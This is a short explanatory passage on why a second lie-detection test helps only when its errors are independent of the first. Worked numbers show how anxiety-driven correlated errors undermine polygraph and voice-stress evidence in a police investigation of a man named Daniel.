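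A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, and the police consider only people who fail both tests. On average, 32 of the 50 who knew would fail both, as would 9.5 of the 950 who didn't know. About 77% of the people who failed both would therefore be people who knew.

The improvement nearly disappears if both tests respond to anxiety. A polygraph might flag a helper because he is terrified of prison, and voice-stress software would probably flag him for the same reason. Suppose the first test flags 40 knowing helpers and 95 deceived ones, and the second test flags 36 of those 40 and 76 of those 95. Of the 112 people who fail both tests, 32% knew, compared with 30% of those who failed the first.

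The same problem affects evidence from behavior. If Daniel dreads bad news, that alone may lead him to leave questions unasked, turn down his friend's offer and ignore letters from the developer. The police would learn more by adding evidence that his anxiety couldn't produce. An innocent Daniel might sweat from fear during an interview in June, so a plan to move the servers in his messages from March would be stronger evidence.
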